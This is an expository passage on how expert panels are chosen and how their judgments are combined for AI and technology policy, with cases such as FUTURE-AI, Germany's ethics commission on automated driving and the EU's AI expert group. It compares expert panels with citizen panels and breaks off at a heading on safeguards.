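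Four kinds of people could claim expertise on the choice between screening settings A and B. A statistician or an engineer can tell whether the trial's figures are likely to hold in another hospital. Someone trained in ethics or law knows the arguments about trading one person's harm against another's, or what equality law allows. A radiographer has seen hundreds of patients come back for further tests and may know how many never return after a frightening letter. A patient who had a needless biopsy or a missed cancer knows what it is like to go through such an error.

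Organisers can check the statistician's record against later results, but not the ethicist's, and philosophers disagree about whether training in ethics improves moral judgment. The patients' knowledge is first-hand but one-sided, because few people have suffered both kinds of error. If the only patient on the panel is the one who had a needless biopsy, the panel already leans towards setting A.

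Official criteria tend to be broad. In 2018, the European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* of its High-Level Expert Group on AI asked for proven competence in AI or a related area, such as business, law, ethics, consumer protection, neuroscience, or arts and media. The list covered almost every professional field but did not include experience of being affected by an AI system. People with that experience could hope to be represented mainly through organisations such as trade unions and consumer groups.

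The choice of panel members affects the panel's judgment, at least in medicine. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found 22 studies that compared members within a panel and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who do not. People whose work was subject to a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Differences between countries followed no clear pattern, and there was little general evidence about which characteristics matter, apart from specialty.

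The first finding has two possible explanations. Surgeons may overrate an operation because they earn their living from it, or they may have seen it help patients whom other doctors never met. Either way, a panel of surgeons and a panel of physicians would probably write different guidelines from the same evidence. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels that mix specialties because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason, but it doesn't prove that mixed panels give better answers. If similar effects occur with AI, developers will be critical of safety rules they would have to follow, and radiologists who already use a screening system will think well of it.

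### Appointment, nomination and open calls

A commissioning body can appoint the experts itself, ask organisations to nominate them, or invite anyone to apply.

| Method | Advantage | Conflict of interest it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Quick, and can reach people who would never apply | The commissioning body can pick people who already agree with it |
| Nomination | Members can speak for a profession, company or union | Members may defend their organisation's position whatever the arguments |
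| Open call | Outsiders have a chance, and the criteria are public | People with a stake in the outcome have the most reason to apply |

An open call reduces favouritism less than it seems to, because the commissioning body still picks from the applicants. Pay also affects who can take part. Members of the EU group received travel expenses but no fee, so a company lawyer could attend on her normal salary while a freelance researcher lost income.

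The European Commission's 2018 call combined all these methods. Some members would serve in a personal capacity, others would represent an interest that several organisations shared, and the remaining seats would go to organisations, which named their own representatives. Only applicants in a personal capacity had to declare their interests and pass a conflict-of-interest check. There is some logic to this, because a company's representative is there to argue the company's case, but it meant that the Commission seated commercial representatives without this check.

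The European Commission used a stricter model for the scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Its call for members set the panel at 60 experts, all serving in a personal capacity, so companies have no seats of their own (European Commission, 2025). Some conflicts of interest will be harder to avoid, since many people who understand the largest models learned about them by working for the developers or with their funding.

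### The steps of a Delphi study

After choosing the members, the organisers need a way to combine their opinions. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, named three main formal methods in health care: the consensus development conference and the nominal group technique, in which experts meet, and the Delphi study, in which they usually answer separately.

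For the screening decision, a Delphi study with 20 experts might go as follows.

1. The organisers turn the question into statements that people can rate. One might be "The service should accept up to 200 more false alarms to find one more case." Moving from setting A to setting B costs about 167 false alarms for each additional case, so anyone who agrees with the statement should find B acceptable.
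2. They fix the rules in advance: the rating scale, the consensus threshold, the number of rounds, and how they will treat people who give no opinion.
3. Each expert rates the statements alone and gives reasons. Suppose 11 of the 20 agree with the statement about false alarms.
4. The organisers send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names. A family doctor has written that false alarms take appointments from patients who have symptoms. A cancer specialist has written that a tumour found a year earlier often needs much milder treatment.
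5. The experts rate the statements again. They can change their answers or keep them, and this time 15 agree.
6. After the last round, the organisers publish the statements that reached the threshold and those that failed, with the remaining objections.

Anonymity lets a junior doctor contradict a famous professor without either of them knowing it. But it also means nobody can ask the cancer specialist how frequent "often" is unless the organisers pass the question on. When four experts change their answers after seeing the spread of ratings, the organisers also can't be sure whether the reasons persuaded them or they simply moved towards the majority.

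### What a threshold can hide

If 15 of 20 experts are in favour, agreement is 75%. Whether that counts as consensus depends on the threshold the organisers chose, and who fills a single seat can change the result.

| Experts in favour | Agreement | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | Fails | Fails |
| 15 | 75% | Passes | Fails |
| 16 | 80% | Passes | Passes |

The wording of the consensus rule matters. If 15 of 20 experts support a statement, it satisfies "at least 75%" but not "more than 75%". The panel's membership matters too. If one supporter falls ill and an opponent takes the seat, the statement fails both tests, whereas if a supporter replaces an opponent, it passes both.

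Organisers rarely choose experts by lot, but a random draw shows how much a panel's result can depend on who is picked. If 75% of a large profession agreed with a statement, a random panel of 20 would reach the 75% threshold about 62% of the time and the 80% threshold about 41% of the time. If only 60% of the profession agreed, those figures would be 13% and 5%, and if 90% agreed, they would be 99% and 96%. With a panel of this size, organisers can usually distinguish overwhelming support from a modest majority, but they can't reliably distinguish 70% support from 80%.

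The denominator can change as well. If two of the five opponents tick "no opinion" and the organisers leave them out, agreement rises from 75% to 83%. People dropping out can have the same effect. Suppose 15 of 24 experts agree in the first round, which is 62.5% and well short of the threshold. If four opponents skip the second round, the same 15 people make up 75% of those who remain, and the study reports a consensus although nobody has changed their mind.

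A percentage also does not show who disagreed. If the 15 supporters were all radiologists and the 5 opponents all family doctors, the panel would have split by profession, and a report that called the statement "agreed" would mislead readers. Organisers can avoid this by publishing each profession's votes.

Organisers who need a higher percentage of agreement can make the statement vaguer, which is easier than persuading anyone. All 20 experts would probably agree that false alarms should be kept to a reasonable level.

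### FUTURE-AI

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline published in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives 30 recommendations for trustworthy AI in healthcare. A group that grew to 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on them over two years, using a modified Delphi method with eight rounds.

| Round | What the experts did | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six groups of three, from European projects on medical imaging, wrote a first list | 55 |
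| 2 | A panel of 72 rated the list online | 22, with 16 disputed points |
| 3 | The panel discussed the disputes and widened the scope from imaging to all healthcare | 30 |
| 4 | Members commented in writing and set separate levels for research tools and tools ready for patients | 30 |
| 5 | Members commented on a draft article | 30 |
| 6 | Organisers invited 44 new experts to vote and comment | 30 |
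| 7 | Four online meetings dealt with the remaining disputes | 30 |
| 8 | The final group voted | 30 |

In the second round, the organisers kept recommendations with more than 90% agreement, a much stricter filter than most Delphi studies use. They discarded those that drew considerable criticism, particularly those that called for a specific method instead of giving general guidance. In the third round, rewording resolved several disputes. At the end, no more than 5% of members disagreed with any recommendation.

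Some of the rewording made the guideline clearer. Under an early version, developers were to train their systems on "diverse, heterogeneous data". Many experts objected that "heterogeneous" was ambiguous, so the panel changed the phrase to "representative data", which at least implies a comparison with the patients the system will serve. In its meetings, the panel also chose feasibility over independence. Some members wanted outside organisations to carry out clinical evaluations, but the panel rejected this as impractical on a large scale, especially where money is short.

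Other recommendations are so general that a developer could satisfy them in almost any way. One is to "investigate and address application specific ethical issues". On fairness, Lekadir and colleagues want a system's performance to be ideally the same, and at least "highly similar", across different groups of patients. A manufacturer whose system misses 4% of cancers in one group and 6% in another could not learn from this whether the gap is acceptable. The generality is understandable in a guideline meant to cover every kind of medical AI in every country, but it means that readers can infer little from agreement of more than 95% about how the same experts would choose between settings A and B.

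Patient advocates joined in the sixth round, along with more social scientists, regulatory experts, and people from Africa, Latin America and Asia. The list of 30 was complete by then, so the newcomers could object to what was on it, but it was late to add a problem that nobody else had thought of.

### Germany's commission on automated driving

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical rules for automated and connected driving, and in June 2017 they published 20. The ministry's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), lists the members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the group, which included law professors, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a former federal prosecutor, and the heads of the German automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. Two members were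 senior managers at the carmakers Daimler and Volkswagen. Thirteen of the 14 were men, and nobody came from an organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or crash victims.

The members split the work among five groups, met five times in full session, questioned outside experts and rode in experimental cars. Under their rules, the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human drivers do. If an accident is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

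A harder question was whether a car may take into account how many people it would harm. In 2006 the Constitutional Court had ruled on a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, holding that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because that treats them as mere instruments. The ethics commission distinguished that case from a program written years before an accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, accepting it was in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

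The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose cars steer towards the smaller group whenever they cannot avoid hitting someone. Deaths would fall overall, but a cyclist who always rides alone would usually be in the smaller group, so her risk might rise.

The commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought a different answer might be right when all of them are already in danger, but reported that it had not reached a consensus on this. The ninth rule reflects this difficulty, forbidding offsetting victims against one another but adding that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". An engineer would need to know exactly how to tell the two apart. Unlike most groups that settle on such a phrase, the commission explained the disagreement behind it and asked for further research.

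The panel included two carmakers, but the evidence that its rules are lenient on manufacturers is mixed. The rules shift responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and operators, require manufacturers to keep improving cars they have already sold, and let users decide what happens to their data. But BMVI's report also states that manufacturers will face no special liability if they do everything that can reasonably be expected of them to make their systems safe. It leaves parliament to decide whether manufacturers or a neutral organisation should run the servers that receive the cars' data.

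The public gave a different answer about personal features. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on an online survey that collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Participants saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose who should die. Three preferences stood out: sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The first agrees with the German rules, the second concerns the point on which the commission could not fully agree, and the third contradicts the ninth rule.

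The survey was a limited measure of public judgment, so the commission's disagreement with it doesn't simply mean that experts overruled the public. The survey's participants were self-selected, spent little time on each case and had no chance to discuss it. They also had to pick one of two outcomes, so they couldn't directly choose for the car to ignore age. The commission's answer, unlike the survey's, had a basis in German constitutional law, which gives every human life equal worth. But that argument relies on a principle the country had already adopted. It doesn't show that 14 experts judge the value of a young life better than millions of other people do, and a country with a different constitution might need a different argument.

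Germany's cabinet quickly adopted an action plan to carry out the report's results, according to Traffic Technology Today. In July 2021 a new law on autonomous driving made part of them binding. It requires a car's collision-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, when danger to human life is unavoidable, not to weigh people by personal characteristics. Parliament followed the experts on age, although the survey had been public for more than two years. The law does not settle whether a car may steer towards one person to avoid several, a question that had divided the commission.

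### The European expert group and its red lines

The EU's High-Level Expert Group had a wider membership and quarreled more publicly. In its 2018 call, the European Commission planned for up to 30 members, but it received nearly 500 applications and eventually chose 52 people. They came from 28 countries and 44% were women, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group.

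The group was less balanced by occupation. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 from industry if lobbying associations are included. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. The software company SAP had an employee in the group, a lobbying association it belonged to also had a seat, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

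Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, later defended the selection in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). He gave the final membership as 50, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from universities, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. He explained that the group also had to advise on policy and investment, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. This is a fair reason to invite many companies to a panel on investment, but a weaker one for having the same people write the ethics guidelines.

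The quarrel was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out entirely. The group had asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops, they listed uses such as autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, said the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope ensured its removal. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

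The final guidelines of April 2019 use neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and list "critical concerns" instead. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already told readers to "remain vigilant for areas of critical concern", so most of the argument took place before the public saw any text. A red line on scoring citizens forbids the practice, whereas a company can respond to a concern by weighing it against the benefits and recording the result. Metzinger (2019) objected in *AI at the service of society*, a presentation at the European Parliament, that sometimes no ethically acceptable trade-off is available. Another account from inside the group, DataEthics' *A human-centric approach to AI*, also describes the treatment of these concerns as "very general".

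At least one deletion resulted from pressure by academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI systems becoming conscious or escaping human control. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if it stayed. The section became a footnote recording that members disagreed. Smuha confirms that views on this subject were irreconcilable, both among the members and among the more than 500 people who commented on the draft.

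The group's rules help to explain both outcomes. It was supposed to adopt its reports by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote, and dissenters could attach their reasons. When a group avoids voting, a few determined members can block a passage, as two academics did. A vote might therefore have saved the red lines, while halving the number of companies would not necessarily have done so. If the red lines had lost the vote, the minority could have published its list alongside the guidelines.

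In extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. Less than three months later, the same group went further in its advice to governments. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* reports that it recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale and asked policymakers to define red lines. Some members were still dissatisfied. Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* quotes Fanny Hidvegi, who found that the new report lacked clarity on safeguards and enforcement. Elected politicians set a red line in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, five years after the experts had failed to put one in their guidelines. The act bans certain kinds of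 social scoring.

### Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers

Companies also use experts in larger numbers and for narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may be thinking of suicide, or who have become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped with the changes. They came from its network of nearly 300 clinicians, who had practised in 60 countries.

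Each of the 170 experts did one or more of these jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of those answers, and giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. They judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

The clinicians often disagreed. Pairs of raters gave an answer the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. For example, if two raters each approved 70% of answers and judged independently, they would both approve 49% and both reject 9%, so they would agree on 58%. The observed agreement is higher than that, but not by a large margin.

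Some of these disagreements may be clinical, such as whether a particular sentence would deepen a delusion. Others may concern values, such as whether to respect or override the wish of a person in despair who wants to talk and asks the chatbot not to mention a helpline again. OpenAI published the rate of agreement, which is more than many companies do, but the rate does not distinguish between the two kinds. The clinicians also did not have to settle their differences. They supplied ratings and advice, and the company decided how to use them.

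In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's new model complied with the company's guides to good behaviour 92% of the time. Outside experts had reviewed those guides, but if clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of answers, a model can follow the guides very closely and still give answers that a fair number of clinicians would reject. OpenAI doesn't mention any role for people who had been through such a crisis themselves, and they might have had strong views on the helpline.

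### Speed, precision and missing members

The German commission and the EU group each took about nine months to produce their rules, and FUTURE-AI took two years. That is little or no faster than a typical citizens' assembly, although people often assume experts are quicker. Experts don't need the time that citizens spend learning the subject, which matters most when the work consists of many small judgments that need training, such as assessing 1,800 answers to people in distress.

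Technical knowledge is a clearer advantage of expert panels. The German commission recognised that cars could not yet predict injuries as reliably as textbook dilemmas require, so it concentrated on preventing such situations.

Experts can also write precisely enough for a legislator to use their words, as the German commission did in its ban on weighing people by age or gender. It managed this where its members agreed and a court had already established the principle. Where members disagreed, the panels tended to use vague phrases such as "may be justifiable", "critical concerns" and "highly similar". A commissioning body can test such a phrase by asking each member, separately, to apply it to a real decision. If all 20 experts endorse "a reasonable level of false alarms", but 11 of them then choose setting A and 9 choose B, they agree on the wording but not on how to apply it.

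Adding patients, pedestrians or trade unionists from the start would broaden an expert panel and cost little. But a wider group has more to disagree about. If it must also reach consensus, it can say less, as the EU group found when it tried to name what AI should never do. A broad panel therefore needs to be able to vote and to publish the minority's reasons.

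## Giving experts a role in a citizen panel

A jury choosing between screening settings A and B needs someone to explain how reliable the trial was and what usually happens to a patient after a false alarm. Experts can do this without taking part in the decision. But jurors cannot easily check what an expert tells them, so an expert can lead them towards an answer, sometimes without meaning to. How great this risk is depends on the expert's role.

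### Five jobs for an expert

In *Experts*, Lightbody and Roberts (2019) distinguish experts who advise from those who provide evidence. A citizen panel can use both kinds, and the organisers can also make experts full members with a vote.

| Job | What the expert contributes | How the expert could steer the screening jury | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the briefing | The same basic facts for everyone | States that setting B finds 96% of cases and puts its 1,500 false alarms in a footnote | Every draft, with reviewers' comments and the author's replies |
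| Expert witness | Answers to questions nobody foresaw | Says that "the science" favours B, when it only supports the figures | A recording, the slides and a declaration of interests |
| Adviser on drafting | Wording that a health service or a parliament can use | Changes "must offer a second test" to "should consider offering" one | The members' wording beside the final wording, with a reason for each change |
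| Member of the oversight board | A check that the briefing and the witnesses are balanced | Turns down a witness who opposes any use of AI in screening | Minutes, including the names of rejected witnesses |
| Expert member | Immediate correction of mistakes, and a vote | Speaks first and often, then votes with colleagues | A count of who spoke, private ballots before and after the discussion, and separate totals for experts and citizens |

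Briefing authors and oversight boards do most of their work before the members arrive, and members can't object that a witness is missing if they never heard of that witness. Outsiders may not be able to object either. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers chose the experts or the people who oversaw the experts' input.

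National climate assemblies have given experts considerable power in these less visible jobs. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK had four expert leads who helped plan the evidence and keep it balanced. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20 had a committee of lawyers who turned the ideas of its 150 members into legal text. A ministry finds it harder to dismiss a proposal as unworkable if it is already written like a law. But a lawyer could turn "protect patients from needless tests" into a duty to reduce false alarms or only a duty to report them, and a member without legal training might not notice the difference.

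### Witnesses in three Scottish juries

Witnesses may have more influence than the discussion that follows their testimony. In a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors' opinions changed more while they gathered information than while they formally deliberated.

A research project studied the witnesses at three juries it held on onshore wind farms. The juries took place in three Scottish towns in the autumn and winter of 2013–14. One town had a wind farm nearby, one faced plans for one, and one had neither. The 47 jurors met on two Saturdays. On the first, each jury heard an introduction from a witness whom the organisers considered neutral, then two witnesses in favour of wind farms and two against. The witnesses answered remaining questions by email but did not attend the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated. Researchers interviewed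 all seven witnesses about six months later and five of them again after the results came out. They also compared the juries with nine other citizen panels on environmental subjects. Each of those panels had at least five witnesses, whereas the Brussels jury on sharing electricity had two.

The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses. One of the seven sat on the board that drew up the list of candidates, and stepped in because nobody else would. No women testified. All three witnesses who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. The board chose not to call people with personal experience of a local wind farm, although at least half the witnesses thought afterwards such testimony would have helped.

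Nobody checked the evidence in advance. The organisers asked for slides beforehand, but none of the witnesses sent any. Witnesses generally considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' poor, and three thought the organisers should have screened the evidence. Jurors found the introductory talk helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that the speaker was neutral. Unlike the advocates, he had no opponent to challenge him.

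Four witnesses doubted how much the jurors could learn, and one thought they had taken in nothing. But researchers who watched the sessions reported that jurors asked mainly about facts, picked apart the witnesses' claims and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. An expert who expects to teach beginners may leave out the doubts and disputes that such jurors want to examine.

The interviews show several ways the choice of witnesses could bias a jury, but they can't show whether this happened. The three juries heard much the same evidence, so nobody knows whether different witnesses would have led them to different recommendations.

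### When better-informed members have a vote

An expert member can correct a mistake as soon as someone makes it, but also has a say in the panel's decision. Useful evidence about mixed panels comes from an Irish convention in which politicians sat with citizens, and from research ethics committees, where lay people sit with scientists.

In 2012 the Irish government set up a convention to consider changes to the constitution. Earlier citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario had excluded politicians, and the main parties stayed silent when the assemblies' proposals went to referendum. The Irish convention included 33 politicians alongside 66 randomly chosen citizens. Like technical experts, politicians know the subject better than most citizens, are used to speaking in public and may have a stake in the result.

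Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, looked for signs that the politicians had dominated the discussions. Politicians tended to reach the microphone first in open sessions, but the small-group discussions were more even. Over eight weekends, note-takers recorded 560 contributions by citizens and 356 by politicians, or about 8.5 per citizen seat and 10.8 per politician seat, so politicians spoke roughly 27% more often. This is only a rough measure of influence because it counts a word of agreement the same as a long speech. When the researchers asked members whether some participants had dominated, 14% of the citizens' responses and 9% of the politicians' were yes.

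As precautions, the organisers gave each table of about eight people a trained facilitator and changed its membership between meetings. Members also voted by secret ballot, so the parties could not dictate how their politicians voted. A British experiment in 2015 compared an assembly of citizens alone with one that included politicians. Citizens in the mixed assembly were more likely to feel that some members dominated, and they mostly meant the politicians. That experiment lasted only two weekends, and Farrell and colleagues suggest that the longer Irish process gave citizens and politicians time to get used to each other.

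Members can prevail without talking more than others. Most Irish politicians oppose changing the electoral system that gave them their seats, and on this subject the convention's opinion moved towards theirs. Of the members who began the weekend in favour of reform, 25% turned against it, while 18% of its opponents moved the other way. Farrell and colleagues take this as some evidence that the politicians affected the outcome, but the evidence is weak because their analysis of the weekend surveys found no significant effect. The politicians may also have had good arguments, since they, unlike the citizens, had fought elections. To separate the effect of good arguments from that of pressure, researchers would need to compare this convention with one that debated the same question without politicians.

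The case for including politicians is that governments will then take the result more seriously. Ireland's convention, which had politicians as members, led to the 2015 referendum that legalized same-sex marriage. But the country's next assembly had no politicians as members, and in 2018 voters followed its recommendation to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. An AI panel may also be able to win the respect of engineers or doctors without giving them a vote.

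Lay members are often outnumbered on research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* reports that committees in Britain's National Health Service have up to 18 members, a third of them lay, and that two reviewers who have read the application closely lead the discussion. Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings of American committees for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). Community members seldom served as the main reviewer and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in the same position. They played a much larger part when they had no review to present, and then talked more than others about the information patients were given in the consent form.

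Knowledge is only part of the explanation, because many scientists on these committees are quiet too. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that chairs and main reviewers at eight leading American medical centres contributed a great deal, while other members contributed little. People who have to introduce a subject tend to lead the discussion of it. On a mixed panel about AI, a citizen could therefore open the discussion of each issue, and an expert could speak second to correct any errors.

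Lay members' view of their own role also seems to matter. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies, some of which reported that scientists dominated the discussion. Most lay members concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists for the rest. In one study, non-scientists on ethics committees thought they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their own communities. The problem can persist even among experienced members. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* reports on interviews with 32 lay members who had served for more than eight years on average. Their experiences were generally positive, but they described intimidation and disrespect from scientists.

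A chair can bring quiet members into the discussion simply by asking for their opinions. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* describes a patient called Richard, who sat on a committee writing a clinical guideline and hardly spoke unless invited to. When the health professionals split over whether to examine how patients manage their own condition, the chair asked Richard for his opinion. He spoke in favour, which helped resolve the dispute.

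### Putting experts and citizens in separate groups

Putting experts and citizens in separate groups prevents the experts from talking over the citizens. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) used separate groups to discuss an Austrian algorithm that scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors at the public employment agency would have used the scores when deciding what support to offer, but the agency shelved the system in 2021, before putting it into use, after objections about privacy.

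The researchers formed eight groups of three to five people. Four groups were made up of people who knew the field, such as job counsellors and trainers. Two were made up of job-seekers and two of other members of the public. Nobody was an expert on AI. Participants read a mock newspaper article about the system and could ask for up to 36 short explanations of its data, workings and purpose. They answered questions about a fictional job-seeker and then had ten minutes to decide together whether the agency should use the system. They also voted privately before and after.

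| Type of group | Privately in favour before | Privately in favour after | Joint answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the field | 5 of 16 | 2 of 16 | No in all four groups |
| Job-seekers | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | No in both groups |
| Other members of the public | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Yes in one group, no in the other |

If all 31 people had voted together at the end, the system would have lost by 20 votes to 11. That total would have hidden the support of half the job-seekers, whose lives the system would have affected. These groups were far too small to represent job-seekers in general, but a combined vote on a larger panel could hide a split in the same way.

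The joint answers did not always reflect what members thought. One group of job-seekers jointly answered no, although three of the five privately voted yes afterwards. In a group of retired people, one member agreed to a joint yes while "leaning towards 'no'", and another mainly wanted to reach an agreement.

Group members also influenced each other. In one group of specialists, a social counsellor examined how the system weighted personal traits and objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. Three members, including the counsellor, went from supporting the system to opposing it. A well-prepared member can evidently have a large effect without formal authority, though here everyone could check the information behind the argument.

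Separation had a drawback for the job-seekers. Both of their groups had trouble with the explanations, and one member gave up on a task, saying "I'm too stupid for that". A counsellor in the room might have helped but might also have taken over. Schmude and colleagues suggest involving the people affected in writing the explanations, which would help them without bringing an expert into the group.

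A Dutch research team ran two online panels of experts on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human giving the order. Of the 33 people invited, 14 took part, in groups of six and eight. They came from the Dutch defence ministry, industry, research, policymaking and a non-governmental organisation. They considered a scenario in which an armed drone is protecting soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road, and detects movement behind a rock. Participants listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options. They then marked the values at stake, such as safety and accountability, discussed them and ranked the options again. The researchers could use the answers of 12 participants.

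| What the drone does when it sees weapons aimed at the soldiers | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the soldiers and does nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies the enemies by face with 99% confidence, then asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks on its own | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies the enemies by face with 99% confidence, then attacks on its own | 5 | 4 |
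| None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The only change was that two neighbouring options swapped places. Most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to, and the researchers suggest that the discussion may have influenced them without their noticing. But people often give slightly different answers when they rank the same things twice. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so it can't show which explanation is right.

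The experts' disagreements are more informative. A specialist in computer vision considered 99% confidence too unreliable, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. A citizens' jury that heard only one of these views would have got the wrong idea of what "the experts" believed. The researchers chose not to add laypeople because they expected them to provide no additional qualitative data, but acknowledged that laypeople might well have ranked the options differently.

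### Dividing the work into three steps

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues proposed a procedure in 1993 that gives stakeholders, experts and citizens different tasks. For the screening decision, it might work like this:

1. Stakeholders name the criteria. The health service asks patient groups, radiographers, family doctors and organisations for ethnic minorities what would make one setting better than the other. They name illnesses found in time, false alarms, appointments taken from other patients, and the way errors fall on different groups.
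2. Experts estimate how each setting would perform on each criterion. They agree that setting B finds six more cases and raises 1,000 more false alarms. They disagree about how many of the six patients would benefit from earlier treatment, and report a range of two to five.
3. Citizens chosen by lot weigh the options. They question the experts about the estimates and then recommend A, B or something else.

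The range changes the trade-off. If five patients benefit, setting B produces 200 additional false alarms for each of them. If only two benefit, it produces 500. A juror who would accept at most 100 false alarms to help one patient should choose A whichever experts are right, and a juror who would accept 600 should choose B. For a juror whose limit is 300, the choice depends on the disputed estimate. That juror could recommend a further trial, or using setting B for a year with a review.

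Experts can still steer the result in the second step. Suppose they combine everything into a single score for "net health benefit". To calculate it, they must weigh a healthy patient's weeks of worry against another patient's earlier treatment. Citizens who then pick the option with the higher score have accepted the experts' value judgment, perhaps without knowing it. Experts can avoid this by giving a separate estimate for each criterion. Stakeholders can also steer the result by leaving out a criterion that matters mainly to people no organisation represents, so citizens should be able to add their own criteria.

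The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for a smaller role for citizens, in which they set the aims of policy and experts determine the means. John Parkinson objects that citizens have good reason to care about means too. For example, a patient may agree with the aim of finding more disease but still object if no human looks at her scan. Renn's procedure takes account of this by having citizens judge whole options instead of aims alone.

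A Polish citizens' assembly on food in 2024 combined experts and citizens in a similar way. According to *Poland Citizens’ Assembly on Food Policy*, by RIFS, a research institute that helped organise the assembly, 16 experts first met online for a two-day group Delphi. In a group Delphi, unlike an ordinary Delphi study, the experts meet. They usually answer in small groups, which then explain their differences to one another. The organisers wanted to learn where the experts agreed, where they could come closer to agreement, and where they would continue to differ.

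Of the 65 citizens selected, 58 came to the first weekend and 52 to the second. They heard ten talks by pairs of experts with different or opposing views. After the talks, members discussed in small groups what had surprised them and what they disagreed with, and each group chose one or two questions for both speakers.

The second weekend began with the results of the group Delphi, and some members were surprised that the experts had not all agreed. The organisers said that subjects without expert or political consensus are ideal for citizens to deliberate on. This is true only of some disagreements. If experts dispute whether a pesticide residue harms people, citizens can't settle that by voting, but they can decide how cautious the government should be while the answer is unknown.

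Members then had 70 minutes to review the experts' recommendations and write new ones. After further discussion and revision, 32 recommendations passed the 80% support threshold. The published list gives the support for each but does not identify those that began with the experts, so readers can't tell how much the citizens added or how many expert proposals they rejected. A column showing where each recommendation originated would have provided this information.

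Stakeholders had a smaller role than in Renn's procedure. The organisers invited organisations to submit their views, and four sent videos, including a bird protection society and an animal welfare group. None was a farmers' union, although farmers had recently protested against the European Green Deal, the EU's environmental programme. If the organisers had asked stakeholders to name criteria at the start, they could have approached the farmers directly.

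### Safeguards

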